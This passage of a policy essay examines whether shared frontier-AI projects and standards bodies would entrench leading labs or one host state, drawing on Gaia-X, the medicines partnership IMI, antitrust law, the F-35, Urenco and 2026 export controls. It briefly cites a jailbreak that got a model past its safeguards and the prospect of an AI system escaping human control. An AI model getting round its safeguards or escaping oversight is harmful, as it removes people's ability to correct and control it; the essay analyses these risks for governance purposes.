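The founding companies may also receive public compute and contracts. A lab has to buy chips and cloud services, and a founding partner like AMD in EFAI is well placed to sell them. Warning signs would include contracts with only one bidder or software that runs on only one supplier's machines.

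Rules that members help to write can burden their rivals even when they apply to everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that safety testing costs each developer $30 million a year. That is less than 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was about $33 billion, but a tenth of the revenue of a developer with annual sales of $300 million. Smaller companies would probably delay models, sell themselves to a larger company or stay just below the size at which the rules start to apply.

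A ban on outside training, like the one MacAskill proposes, would entrench the leading companies most directly, because a newcomer could not become a frontier developer without permission from the project it wanted to challenge. Evidence would be easy to collect by counting how many outsiders applied, how many got permission and how long they waited. It would also be a bad sign if nobody applied.

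### Gaia-X and the American cloud companies

Europe has already argued about whether to let dominant companies into a project meant to reduce dependence on them. Germany and France started Gaia-X in 2019 because European companies and governments kept so much of their data with American cloud providers. Its 22 founding members included the French cloud company Scaleway. Gaia-X wrote common rules and technical specifications so that customers could compare providers and move data between them, but it didn't build its own cloud.

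Amazon, Microsoft and Google soon joined, as did China's Alibaba and Huawei. In November 2021 Scaleway said it would not renew its membership. It complained that the association's original aims were being sidetracked and that the result favoured the existing, unbalanced market.

The association's defenders answered that only companies headquartered in Europe could sit on its board, so the Americans took part without running it. They also argued that most European customers already used American clouds, and that a standard for moving data would help little if the biggest providers ignored it. Gaia-X later offered a top label reserved for services under European control.

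A company can influence a standard without a board seat if it can send more engineers to the working groups than anyone else. But the market figures don't show that Gaia-X entrenched the American providers. Synergy Research Group, a market research company, estimated that European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. Most of that fall came before Gaia-X had done anything, so it is fairer to criticize Gaia-X for not reversing the trend.

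A shared AI lab that admitted OpenAI or Google would face the same choice as Gaia-X, with more at stake. The lab would depend on these companies for methods and staff, whereas Gaia-X asked the large providers to follow a common specification. A company that threatened to leave the lab would therefore have far more influence than Amazon had in Gaia-X.

### Drug companies and Europe's medicines partnership

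The Innovative Medicines Initiative (IMI) was a research partnership between the European Commission and EFPIA, the trade association of Europe's large drug companies. It ran in two phases from 2008 and funded work such as drug-safety tests, disease data and antibiotics research. Each side held half the votes on the governing board, so the industry could block any research topic it disliked.

Global Health Advocates, a campaign group, argued in *More Private Than Public* (2020) that companies had used this power to direct public money towards their own priorities. Its most damaging example was that the companies did not take up the Commission's 2017 suggestion that IMI work on faster approval of vaccines for new diseases, as the Guardian reported in May 2020. Critics also objected that the companies contributed mostly in kind, which made the value of their contributions hard for outsiders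 to check.

IMI replied that infectious diseases had been a priority from the beginning, and pointed to a €20 million project on diseases that pass from animals to people. It had also opened an emergency call for Covid-19 research in March 2020.

The budget supports part of each account:

| | First phase, 2008–2013 | Second phase, 2014–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| EU budget | Up to €1 billion | Up to €1.638 billion |
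| Drug companies, mostly in kind | €1 billion | €1.425 billion |
| Other partners | None | €213 million |

On paper, the companies nearly matched the public money. EFPIA's members couldn't receive the EU's cash, which went to universities, small companies, hospitals and patient groups. So the public did not simply subsidise the largest firms. But a drug company still gains something if it gets a university to work on its preferred question.

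The Commission's own evaluators were more favourable than the campaigners. They credited IMI with getting rival companies to work together and share data with universities, which had seldom happened on that scale. They found much less evidence that it had led to new or better medicines for patients, perhaps partly because drugs take so long to develop. Neither group measured whether IMI had made it harder for new companies to compete, so the case is weak evidence about entrenchment, although it is good evidence about who sets a partnership's agenda.

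A shared AI lab could copy IMI's ban on paying large companies, but should not give them half the votes on what to study. It could also have an outside auditor value their contributions. Compute has a market price, so it should be easier to value than a drug company's old trial data.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The sharpest current dispute about entrenchment concerns a proposed standards body that would test AI models but not train them. Hassabis set out a version of it in his July framework. Deutscher (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body*, reported that companies would at first submit their models voluntarily, 30 days before release, and that the tests would change every quarter. The board would consist of independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for others to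 use.

Hassabis wanted the US government involved. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* reports that the White House drafted an order for a body run jointly with industry, but that it stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang objected in public. The administration then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on a body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they planned to go ahead without government oversight.

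The Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting accidents, and it would certify outside auditors. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody has explained how SAFA would punish a company that broke its rules. The founders modelled SAFA on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers under the oversight of a federal agency. No federal agency would oversee SAFA, so it would lack one of FINRA's main protections against capture.

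Superbiz's *Miliarderzy poszli do Trumpa. W tle wielka walka o przyszłość AI* reported, citing American newspapers, that Zuckerberg, Huang and Elon Musk each lobbied President Trump against an industry-funded regulator. They argued that it would raise the cost of entering the market and lock in the lead of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Zuckerberg thinks companies already have enough reason to make safe products, because unsafe ones would drive away customers and bring lawsuits.

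Hassabis answers that models below the frontier, including those of start-ups and university researchers, would be exempt. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* describes this as sidestepping the charge of capture. The exemption does answer the complaint about start-ups. The plan might even help them in the early stage, since the leaders would wait 30 days before a release and their smaller competitors wouldn't.

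It is a weaker answer to Meta. 李 reported that Meta and many open-source developers would probably escape the first round of tests, but would come under the standards if their models became capable enough. SAFA would decide how capable is enough. The companies most likely to challenge the leaders are those just below that threshold, and they could reach the frontier and find that their rivals had designed the tests to suit the way they already work. Open-source developers have a particular reason to worry, because a rule that requires a company to monitor its users or switch off a model is hard to follow once anyone can download the weights.

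The objectors have interests of their own. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train large models. Zuckerberg, who objects to three rivals writing the rules, drafted the White House accord himself, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

SAFA was still a plan in late October, when Infobae reported that it would launch at the end of 2026 or in early 2027. The founders hadn't settled who could join, or how SAFA would divide any testing with the US government's existing centre. Hassabis has since been promoting a set of principles that King Charles III launched on 4 December. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reported that Hassabis stepped down in August from running Google's AI work and is now Google DeepMind's chair.

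Until those decisions are public, the charge against SAFA is plausible but unproven. The founders could answer much of the objection by giving smaller developers real power over the tests and publishing the reasons for each threshold. FINRA offers a precedent for sharing power with smaller firms, since it reserves as many board seats for small brokers as for large ones.

### Capture can also mean no rules

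For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about what capture by the industry would look like, who was trying to influence policy, and how. The experts worried mainly that companies would get no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. They were less worried about strict rules that shut out small rivals, which SAFA's critics fear.

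The experts described several ways in which companies gain influence:

| Channel | Experts who mentioned it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying | 13 |
| Academic capture: influencing researchers, for instance through funding | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials learn | 9 |
| Status: officials defer to admired people in the industry | 7 |
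| Media capture: shaping news coverage | 7 |

These numbers show how many experts raised each channel, not how often companies use it or whether it works. Seventeen people are also too few to represent everyone who works on AI policy. The study is most useful for its list of channels, and a partnership would widen several of them. Officials who work beside company engineers every day would learn a lot, but mostly from those engineers. A university that relies on the partnership for compute may hesitate to criticise the partnership's members.

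On this broader view of capture, both sides of the SAFA dispute look suspect. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic may want rules that suit them, and Meta and Nvidia may have captured policy by persuading the White House to drop the federal version. The outcome is poor for anyone worried about capture, because the founders' remaining plan has less public supervision than the one the objectors helped to stop.

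Wei and his co-authors recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, independent funding, and greater transparency. A partnership could provide the first two, but the experts' independence would then depend on who controls the budget.

### What competition law allows

Companies can cooperate on research without breaking competition law, and both the United States and the EU have special rules to encourage this. The US law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, has covered joint research since 1984, joint production since 1993 and standards bodies since 2004. The EU's current regulation took effect in 2023.

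| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What members gain | Courts must weigh a venture's benefits against its harms; a venture that notifies the authorities within 90 days risks only single damages | The agreement is exempt from the ban on anticompetitive agreements |
| Limit on size | None | Competitors may together hold at most 25% of the market |
| Access to results | Members decide | Every member must get full access to the final results |
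| Not protected | Unnecessary exchanges about prices, costs or sales; limits on members' other research, unless needed to protect secrets | Fixed prices; most limits on output; bans on members' own research in unrelated fields or after the project ends |

The reduction in damages matters because people who win an American competition case normally receive three times their loss. If customers proved that a joint project had cost them $1 billion, its members would owe $3 billion, or $1 billion if they had notified the government of the project. Members who gave notice could still lose the case, and the government could still sue to stop the project.

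A joint laboratory for testing models or securing datacentres would fit well under the American law, but an agreement to train more slowly probably would not, because it limits what members do in their own laboratories. The law firm Holland & Knight concludes in *AI Pacing Agreements* that the act gives such agreements only partial protection.

SAFA, by contrast, can get the 2004 amendment's protection only as a standards body that is open, balances the interests involved, and gives people a way to appeal. Even then, the amendment would protect SAFA but not the companies that take part in it. SAFA's founders therefore have a legal reason to admit rivals as well as a political one.

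In Europe, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would almost certainly exceed the 25% limit. A joint project could still be legal, but they would have to show that it brought real benefits, passed a fair share on to customers, restricted competition no more than necessary and left enough competition in the market. EFAI should have an easier time, since its two named partners mostly sell different things.

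### Why a joint slowdown is harder to defend

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Washington for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk about slowing down. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said companies could discuss safety without one. *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, in The Indian Express, reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, found the request suspicious because the same companies were also asking for regulation. He compared the combination to "moat-digging". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of Cohere, also accused the incumbents of trying to shape the rules. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026), in Washington Monthly, called the request a ruse.

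Officials seem fairly relaxed about narrower cooperation. The head of the Justice Department's competition division has offered to meet any lab with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He alluded to a 2014 government statement that companies may normally share technical information about cyberattacks. That statement concerned threats and defences, so it doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on how fast to develop a product or when to release it.

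Lawyers disagree about the slowdown itself. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* quotes John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, who thinks the labs have trapped themselves by talking about going slower. In his view, they could have agreed on safety procedures and treated any delay as a side effect. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's competition division, argues that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe is already legal and helps competition in the end.

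A 1978 Supreme Court decision gives the labs reason for caution. An American society of engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected this defence because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was harmful. Labs that say "we must all slow down because we compete" are making an argument close to the engineers'. It would be easier to defend the claim that a particular test takes three months and nobody should release a model without it.

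Companies can also claim to be cooperating on safety while agreeing to limit it. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A group of AI labs could likewise agree not to exceed a minimum safety standard.

A private lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement to slow development that could harm paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Nobody has yet proved that such an agreement exists.

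### Why a merger would fall outside the protection

The research laws wouldn't cover a merger of the leading labs, as in Altman's "Demis plan", because they apply only to a defined project between companies that otherwise remain competitors. If OpenAI and Anthropic merged, they would stop competing on price, on products and for staff, and they couldn't easily separate again. American law prohibits mergers that may substantially reduce competition, and the EU has a similar test.

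US officials often begin reviewing a merger by adding up the squares of the companies' market shares. Under their 2023 guidelines, they presume harm if the merger raises the total by more than 100 and leaves it above 1,800. Suppose three labs each have a quarter of the market. Merging them would raise their contribution to the total from 1,875 (3 × 25²) to 5,625 (75²), an increase of 3,750. The labs could try to rebut the presumption, but few mergers exceed the threshold by so much.

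They would then need Congress to pass an exemption, or a court to accept that safety outweighed the loss of competition. After the reaction to Amodei's much smaller request, neither looks likely soon. A looser arrangement, in which the labs stay separate and run one joint project, has a better chance of being allowed. Newcomers would also have better prospects under it, because a member that disliked the project could leave and compete.

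### Which safeguards have a record

Giving non-members access has some of the best evidence behind it, but that evidence also shows an important limit. In 1956 the US government made AT&T's Bell System license all its existing patents without royalties. Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (2020) that this led to a lasting rise in innovation by other companies. But they found no effect in telephone equipment, where Bell could still keep competitors out. If a shared lab let outsiders use its models to build medical software, that would probably help medical software companies, but it would do little for a rival developer that couldn't get chips or permission to train.

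Publishing results has also worked. In the race to read the human genome, the public project released its data quickly, while the company Celera restricted use of its own for up to two years. Heidi Williams, in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2013), found 20% to 30% less later research and product development on the genes whose data Celera had restricted. A shared AI lab couldn't publish methods that might help criminals or hostile states, but it could publish its safety tests and ordinary research, and explain what it withheld.

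Open admission would have stopped Sematech from turning Hitachi away, but in Gaia-X it let in the companies whose power the founders wanted to reduce. A useful open-admission rule would admit any qualified company and charge it in proportion to its size. A lab could also admit incumbents as contributors without giving them a say over who else may join.

Caps on votes limit formal power. Intelsat's 40% cap meant that its largest investor needed other investors' support to win a vote. Gaia-X kept foreign companies off its board entirely, yet Scaleway still thought those companies had too much influence. A cap on company votes should therefore come with public minutes and paid staff who can do the technical work themselves.

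An end date offers limited protection because partners can renew the partnership. When IMI's second phase ended, the EU set up a successor with the drug industry again among its partners. Sematech members' head start shrank, but only after outsiders and equipment makers complained. An end date is more convincing if the partnership stops automatically and an independent body must approve any extension.

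I expect wide licensing and early publication would help newcomers the most of these safeguards, but they would also be the hardest to reconcile with secrecy.

### Is a temporary monopoly worth it?

Brundage and MacAskill both want a project with enough of a lead to slow down when it needs to. Even people who dislike monopolies could accept their argument. A later government can correct a monopoly's high prices and slower innovation, but if an AI system escapes human control, there may be nobody able to correct anything. If competition makes losing control more likely, a few years of monopoly could be worth accepting.

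This argument can be strong, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a monopoly costs the world $500 billion a year for five years, or $2.5 trillion in all, and a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, which is less than one year of the world's output. The benefit would match the monopoly's cost if the monopoly reduced the chance of the catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points. People who fear human extinction would put the loss far higher and accept a smaller reduction.

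Suppose there is a 10% chance that the monopoly lasts another 50 years. That adds $2.5 trillion to the expected cost, so the required reduction doubles to 5 percentage points. If there is also only a 50% chance that the monopolist uses its lead for safety work, the lead has to reduce the danger by 10 percentage points when it does. The argument may still hold, but it now depends on how the monopolist behaves.

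That dependence is the best reason to reject it. Outsiders would be asking the project to give up its power when they were least able to insist, as with the promise to renegotiate MacAskill's interim terms. The project would also have no competitor whose results could expose its mistakes. Infobae reported that Altman made a similar point on a podcast in July. He said it would be terrible for one company, person or model to have more power than everyone else combined, and that the long-term result would be a disaster even if it made the world safer for a while.

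Supporters can reply that competition isn't producing much restraint either. But the developers could slow down together under inspection while remaining separate companies. That would be harder to enforce than a pause inside one organisation, and a company might cheat. It would still leave other developers able to take over if one failed or abused its position, so it seems worth trying before anyone hands all frontier development to a single project.

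## Whether one state would control a partnership

A single project would have to be based in some country. Even if its members wrote careful voting rules, the country with the datacentres, or the country whose companies made the chips, could still decide who gets to use the model.

### Votes and keys

A member has formal control if the founding agreement gives it votes, vetoes or the right to appoint directors. It has practical control if it can run the model, or stop others from running it, whatever the members agreed. The host country has some practical control because everyone who works there must obey its laws. Practical control can also come from hosting the compute, supplying the chips, issuing export permits, holding the weights or granting security clearances.

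In a hypothetical lab with four member countries, A holds 30% of the votes and hosts all the computers. B holds 40%, and its leading AI company trained the model. C and D hold 15% each. Excluding a member takes two-thirds of the votes.

| What the lab needs | Who controls it |
|---|---|
| Buildings, electricity and guards | A |
| New chips and the permits to export them | B |
| The keys that unlock the encrypted weights | B's company |
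| Security clearance for the engineers | B |

A can lose access by a vote, because B, C and D together have 70%. With 34% of the votes, A could have blocked its own exclusion. But B can exclude A without a vote, because B's government can order the company to stop serving foreigners. Once the company withholds the keys, A still has the building and its chips but can't read the file. A could cut off the electricity in retaliation, which would hurt the others but wouldn't restore its own access.

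Hosting the computers therefore puts a country in a strong position only if it can also unlock the model, staff the site and replace the chips. In a project built around OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, the United States would have most of this power even if the computers stood in Canada.

### What Britain got from the F-35

The F-35 fighter programme, Belfield's preferred model, has already had such a dispute. Britain, the only top-tier partner, promised about $2 billion towards development, roughly a tenth of the expected cost. In the middle tier, Italy promised about $1 billion and the Netherlands about $800 million. Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark promised between $100 million and $200 million each.

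The aircraft depends on its software, and the US government restricts the export of that software. In March 2006 Britain's procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told a US Senate committee that Britain couldn't buy the jets unless it had enough access to the technology to operate them on its own terms. Two months later, President Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to use, maintain and upgrade the aircraft, so that it kept "operational sovereignty" over it. In December Drayson signed Britain up to the production stage and said he had the assurances he needed.

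Those assurances covered what Britain could do with the jets but didn't include the source code. In 2009 an American official on the programme said that no partner would receive it. Britain can prepare its own data files, which help the aircraft recognise enemy radars, but does so in a shared laboratory on an air force base in Florida.

That is still much more than an ordinary customer would get. Britain probably got it because Drayson made his threat before committing to production, when the programme still needed British orders.

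Turkey did worse, even though it was a paying partner that said it had spent about $1.4 billion, and its factories made parts for every customer's aircraft. In July 2019 Washington removed it from the F-35 programme because it had bought a Russian air-defence system. The first jets built for Turkey stayed in the United States. The eight remaining partners made a new agreement without Turkey only after Washington had already excluded it in practice. Washington had a serious reason, since it feared that the Russian system would collect data on the jet's weaknesses. An AI partnership would also give the leading state plenty of serious reasons to exclude a partner.

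### Urenco and the stolen designs

Urenco comes closer to a partnership without a dominant state. It uses centrifuges to enrich uranium for power stations. These fast-spinning machines could also make material for a bomb. In March 1970, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Treaty of Almelo, in which they agreed to develop the technology together.

Under the treaty, Urenco's managers run the plants, find customers and try to make a profit, while a joint committee of the three governments handles sensitive questions such as security rules, the classification of information and any transfer of the technology to another country. Each government has one vote and decisions must be unanimous, so any of the three can block a transfer.

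Ownership matters less under this arrangement than it would in a normal company. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German energy companies share the rest. In 2013 Britain announced plans to sell its third but never sold it. It could consider a sale because its veto comes from the treaty rather than its shares.

Practical control is also divided, since each of the three countries hosts an enrichment plant. When Urenco's technology went to France and the United States, the governments made further treaties, and the operators there received the centrifuges as sealed units they could run but not examine. An AI lab could try something similar by placing sealed servers in member countries. The members could use the model without seeing the weights, though they would still need the lab for repairs and updates.

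None of this stopped A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who began working in 1972 for a Dutch engineering laboratory, a subcontractor to Urenco's Dutch partner. In 1974 his employer sent him to the Almelo plant for about two weeks to help translate German documents on the newest centrifuge designs. He copied what he could, left for Pakistan at the end of 1975, and led an enrichment programme that closely followed those designs. His network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because he hadn't been properly summoned.

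The three governments could veto every official transfer, but Khan bypassed them through a translation job at a contractor. A frontier lab would have many such contractors, including cloud companies, outside testers and the firms that maintain the servers.

### Export controls on Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used its practical control over AI several times without owning any part of the companies involved. The best documented case is the order of 12 June against Anthropic, because the company published its own account the same day. The order to suspend access covered every foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that officials gave no details of their security concern in their letter.

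The company believed the cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It had seen only a narrow one, which revealed minor software flaws that other public models could also find. Amazon had reported the problem to the government, according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave a different account in October, saying that Anthropic had refused to pull back the model and was under export controls within two hours. Anthropic didn't mention a refusal and called the affair a misunderstanding. Both sides had a reputation to protect, and outsiders can't tell from these accounts who is right.

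The US government lifted the controls after 18 days, with conditions. Anthropic promised to work with the government on security for these two models and future ones, and to report malicious use. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the controls, according to *Anthropic Export Controls*, a summary of the official letter by the small outlet The AZB. If that summary is accurate, the government gained continuing influence over Anthropic's releases without owning shares or having a vote in the company.

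Michael wants to keep export controls available for use against AI companies. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reported that he said yes when asked whether they were a proper way to keep the companies in line. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported that he compared them with past limits on exporting encryption and said the executive branch had many other tools, including the Justice Department. His remarks carry some weight because he is also a vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, where he handles relations with the companies.

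The government had made a heavier threat in February, when a senior defence official said the Pentagon would use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to serve it. Copp and Duncan, in *Hegseth threatens to force AI firm to share tech, escalating Anthropic standoff*, quoted an expert who wasn't sure anyone had ever used the law that way. Export controls look more dependable, since Anthropic complied with them the same evening.

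*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that companies give way because they have no common standard for who may see a model and when, so each one negotiates with Washington alone. A company that the Pentagon has just labelled a supply chain risk is in a poor position to refuse. A shared standard wouldn't remove the pressure, but companies could resist it together. The commentary calls the danger capture, in this case of companies by the government.

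### Britain's testers wait for permission

Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models before their release under voluntary agreements with the developers. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations to see both of the suspended Anthropic models in advance, as Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. By September the institute had lost this early access for the next version, Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September to American organisations only.

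ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quoted a letter to a parliamentary committee in which the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed this. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it hadn't lost all access.

The American request behind the change is less certain. Anonymous officials told Politico that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The American explanation, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, was that Washington wanted to secure its own systems first. That is a reasonable aim, but it means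 that Britain could test American models only when Washington was ready.

On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced in a speech that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Narayan 2026, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, UK government). He said he had worked with the US government and the labs for several weeks "to retain access" (ANI, *Build machines that serve us*). Bloomberg described the result as the reversal of an American policy (*UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, NDTV Profit). The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* was more careful, noting that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

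Whatever exactly happened, Britain couldn't settle it alone. Asked how long the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Britain shares its most secret intelligence with the United States and runs what Bloomberg calls the best-funded agency of this kind. If it has to negotiate for access, Italy or South Korea should expect to as well.

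### The "trusted partners" talks

The June order came three days before a G7 summit in France, where leaders discussed a way around it. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) first reported the scheme, under which the US government would let a limited number of "trusted partners" use advanced American models. The partners, which could be countries or companies, would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks from rivals such as China, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*.

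European leaders politely asked for access. Von der Leyen said it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides that Europeans could safely use the best models. The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) reported that the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said the technology's potential should be available to all countries. Macron appealed to American self-interest, arguing that nobody would buy American AI if they feared it could be shut off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. He expected progress on broadening access within weeks.

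Washington lifted the order two weeks later, which restored the previous situation but gave no one a right to access. Diplomats had called the talks "delicate and evolving", and RUSI found that the summit had ended inconclusively. The September request to withhold models from Britain suggests that even a close ally still could not depend on access.

A partner under such a scheme would have access in practice but no formal control. The United States would choose the partners and could presumably drop them. Unlike the members of a shared lab, the partners wouldn't have to pay for training, and the scheme could start as soon as the US government approved it.

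### Does sharing a project divide power or collect it?

MacAskill's plan for an international project is motivated by the fear that one leader could use AGI to escape all restraint. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) describes how this could happen. Whoever builds AGI has to decide what principles it follows, and the project's governing board would probably make the final decision. If the AI then improved itself very quickly, the project could soon have abilities that nobody else could match. It might automate most of the economy, build an army, or disarm other countries without a fight. It would then be a world government in practice, and would share power only if it chose to.

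The two authors think a private company is the least likely to end up in this position, because its own government could take it over first. Washington showed in June that it could stop a model within hours, which partly supports their view, but directing a company's research against its will would be much harder. They also expect that a government that waited too long would seize the company in haste and without allies. They would prefer that several democracies set up the project in advance.

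Their main argument for several governments is a small calculation. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy wants to rule without limits. If one leader controls the project, the danger is 20%. If two leaders would have to conspire, it falls to 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, and with four leaders it is 0.16%:

chance of autocracy = 0.2ⁿ, where n is the number of leaders who would have to agree

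The formula's result depends on n, the number of founders that must agree to a decision. Under MacAskill's rules, a major decision needs the consent of six founders, which would make the danger tiny. But the United States could take ordinary decisions alone with its 52%, so for those n is one. It is also one if the host can send soldiers to take over the datacentre. The danger comes mostly from practical control of this kind, which a calculation based on the formal rules doesn't measure.

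It also assumes that the leaders go wrong independently, but a war or a wave of terrorism could push all of them in the same direction. If there is a 5% chance of such a crisis, the total danger can't fall below 5%, however many countries join. In a comment on the essay, Ebenezer Dukakis raised a similar worry that voters in different democracies might split along the same political lines, which would leave the world with one big electorate and one point of failure. He would design institutions to withstand several failures at the same time.

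The opposing argument, which MacAskill accepts, is that a joint project creates the concentration of power it is meant to control. Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power as a disadvantage of an international project compared with regulated private companies, but it counts the restraint on any single country as an advantage compared with a project run by the US government alone. The two sides therefore mostly disagree about what the alternative to a joint project is.

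Suppose, using invented numbers, that several developers compete and there is a 10% chance that one gets so far ahead that nobody can restrain it. If there is a 20% chance that whoever then controls it is a would-be autocrat, the danger of an unrestrained autocrat is 2%. A joint monopoly would be far ahead by design. If four leaders would have to conspire and their intentions are independent, the danger is 0.16%, much lower than under competition. Adding the 5% chance of a common crisis raises the danger to about 5.2%, which is higher than under competition. If the host can seize the project alone, the danger is at least 20%.

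Nobody knows the real figures, but the example suggests that a joint project is safer than competition only if its members are truly independent and the host can't take it over. Competition looks worse the more one expects a sudden jump in AI ability. It also has dangers that the calculation leaves out, such as developers cutting corners on safety.

MacAskill and Hadshar prefer democracies partly because their citizens are less attracted to strongmen. They cite a survey in which 64% of respondents across 24 countries approved of being governed by the army or a strong leader. In the countries likely to join an international project, the figure was 31%, which is still uncomfortably high for an institution that might govern the world. Another commenter on the essay added that voters and courts have never had to restrain a government that could gain so much power so quickly. He suggested training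 AI on many small computers owned by many people, but admitted that this might not be possible yet.

### How China and other outsiders might respond

A government that expects a rival coalition to become a world government has strong reasons to prevent it. MacAskill and Hadshar say it might steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the datacentres. They suggest offering outsiders large benefits and believable promises to respect their sovereignty, but giving dictatorships little formal power.

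Under the draft treaty, China could join as an ordinary member. It has about 17% of the world's people, so it would get roughly 0.9% of the total equity from the portion reserved for countries that keep the rules, if every country qualified. That share alone would not give it a board seat, which requires more than 1% of the investment. Even if China bought all of the equity on general sale, it would hold about 24% of the total, and the nine founders could pass any decision without it.

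Beijing would thus be giving up its own frontier training in return for profits, some access and a promise. The promise is weak because, if the project succeeded, its members would be strong enough to break it, and China would have no model of its own to use as leverage. The offer might attract a small country with no hope of building AGI, but China would probably see secretly training a model or openly speeding up as safer, at least until inspections made both difficult.

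The G7 scheme would face the same suspicion. The National reported that one source at the summit described it as a way to keep China from catching up with American and European technology.

Other countries outside the partnership are more likely to look for another supplier than to fight. RUSI expects American restrictions to push countries towards models with public weights, many of which are Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Huawei promotes DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. An American-led partnership that shared too little could therefore strengthen China, the competitor it was meant to stay ahead of. That risk gives the United States a reason to treat its partners well even if no treaty requires it.

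### Which safeguards a determined host could break

Suppose the host has decided to take over the project or to shut a member out, and accepts the diplomatic damage. The usual safeguards would then look like this:

| Safeguard | How the host could get round it | What the other members would still have |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority votes | Ignore the result | A public grievance |
| Guaranteed access | Issue an export order or pass a new law | Perhaps a claim for compensation |
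| Weights divided among the members | Copy them from a machine that is running the model | Locked copies of models not yet in use |
| Compute in several countries | Withhold new chips, repairs and engineers | Working machines, perhaps for several years |
| Exit rights | Let the members leave | Their own money and supplies, but no model |

Compute abroad is the hardest safeguard for the host to remove, because the host would have to use force in another country to seize it. But its value depends on the allies staying together. In MacAskill's plan, the United States would have half of the computing capacity and the other eight founders would have the rest, so together they would match the host. An ally on its own would have, on average, an eighth of the host's capacity and might not be able to do much with it.

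Splitting the key to a model's weights among the members protects the group better than it protects any one member. If six of nine founders must agree to unlock a model, four of them can keep it locked, and the host can't open a stored copy alone. But an ally shut out by the others has only one part of the key, which is useless by itself. That ally needs a complete copy of the model and its own chips to run it on.

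Giving every founder a complete copy would solve that problem but create others. Any of the nine governments could remove the model's safeguards, none could be sure the rest had paused, and one thief like Khan in any of the nine could spread the model further. Sealed servers, modeled on Urenco's arrangement, seem like a fair compromise. A member would keep working access for as long as the machines lasted, and the weights would be harder to steal. The servers would have to work without regular permission from the host, because otherwise the host could cut off access as it could with a subscription.

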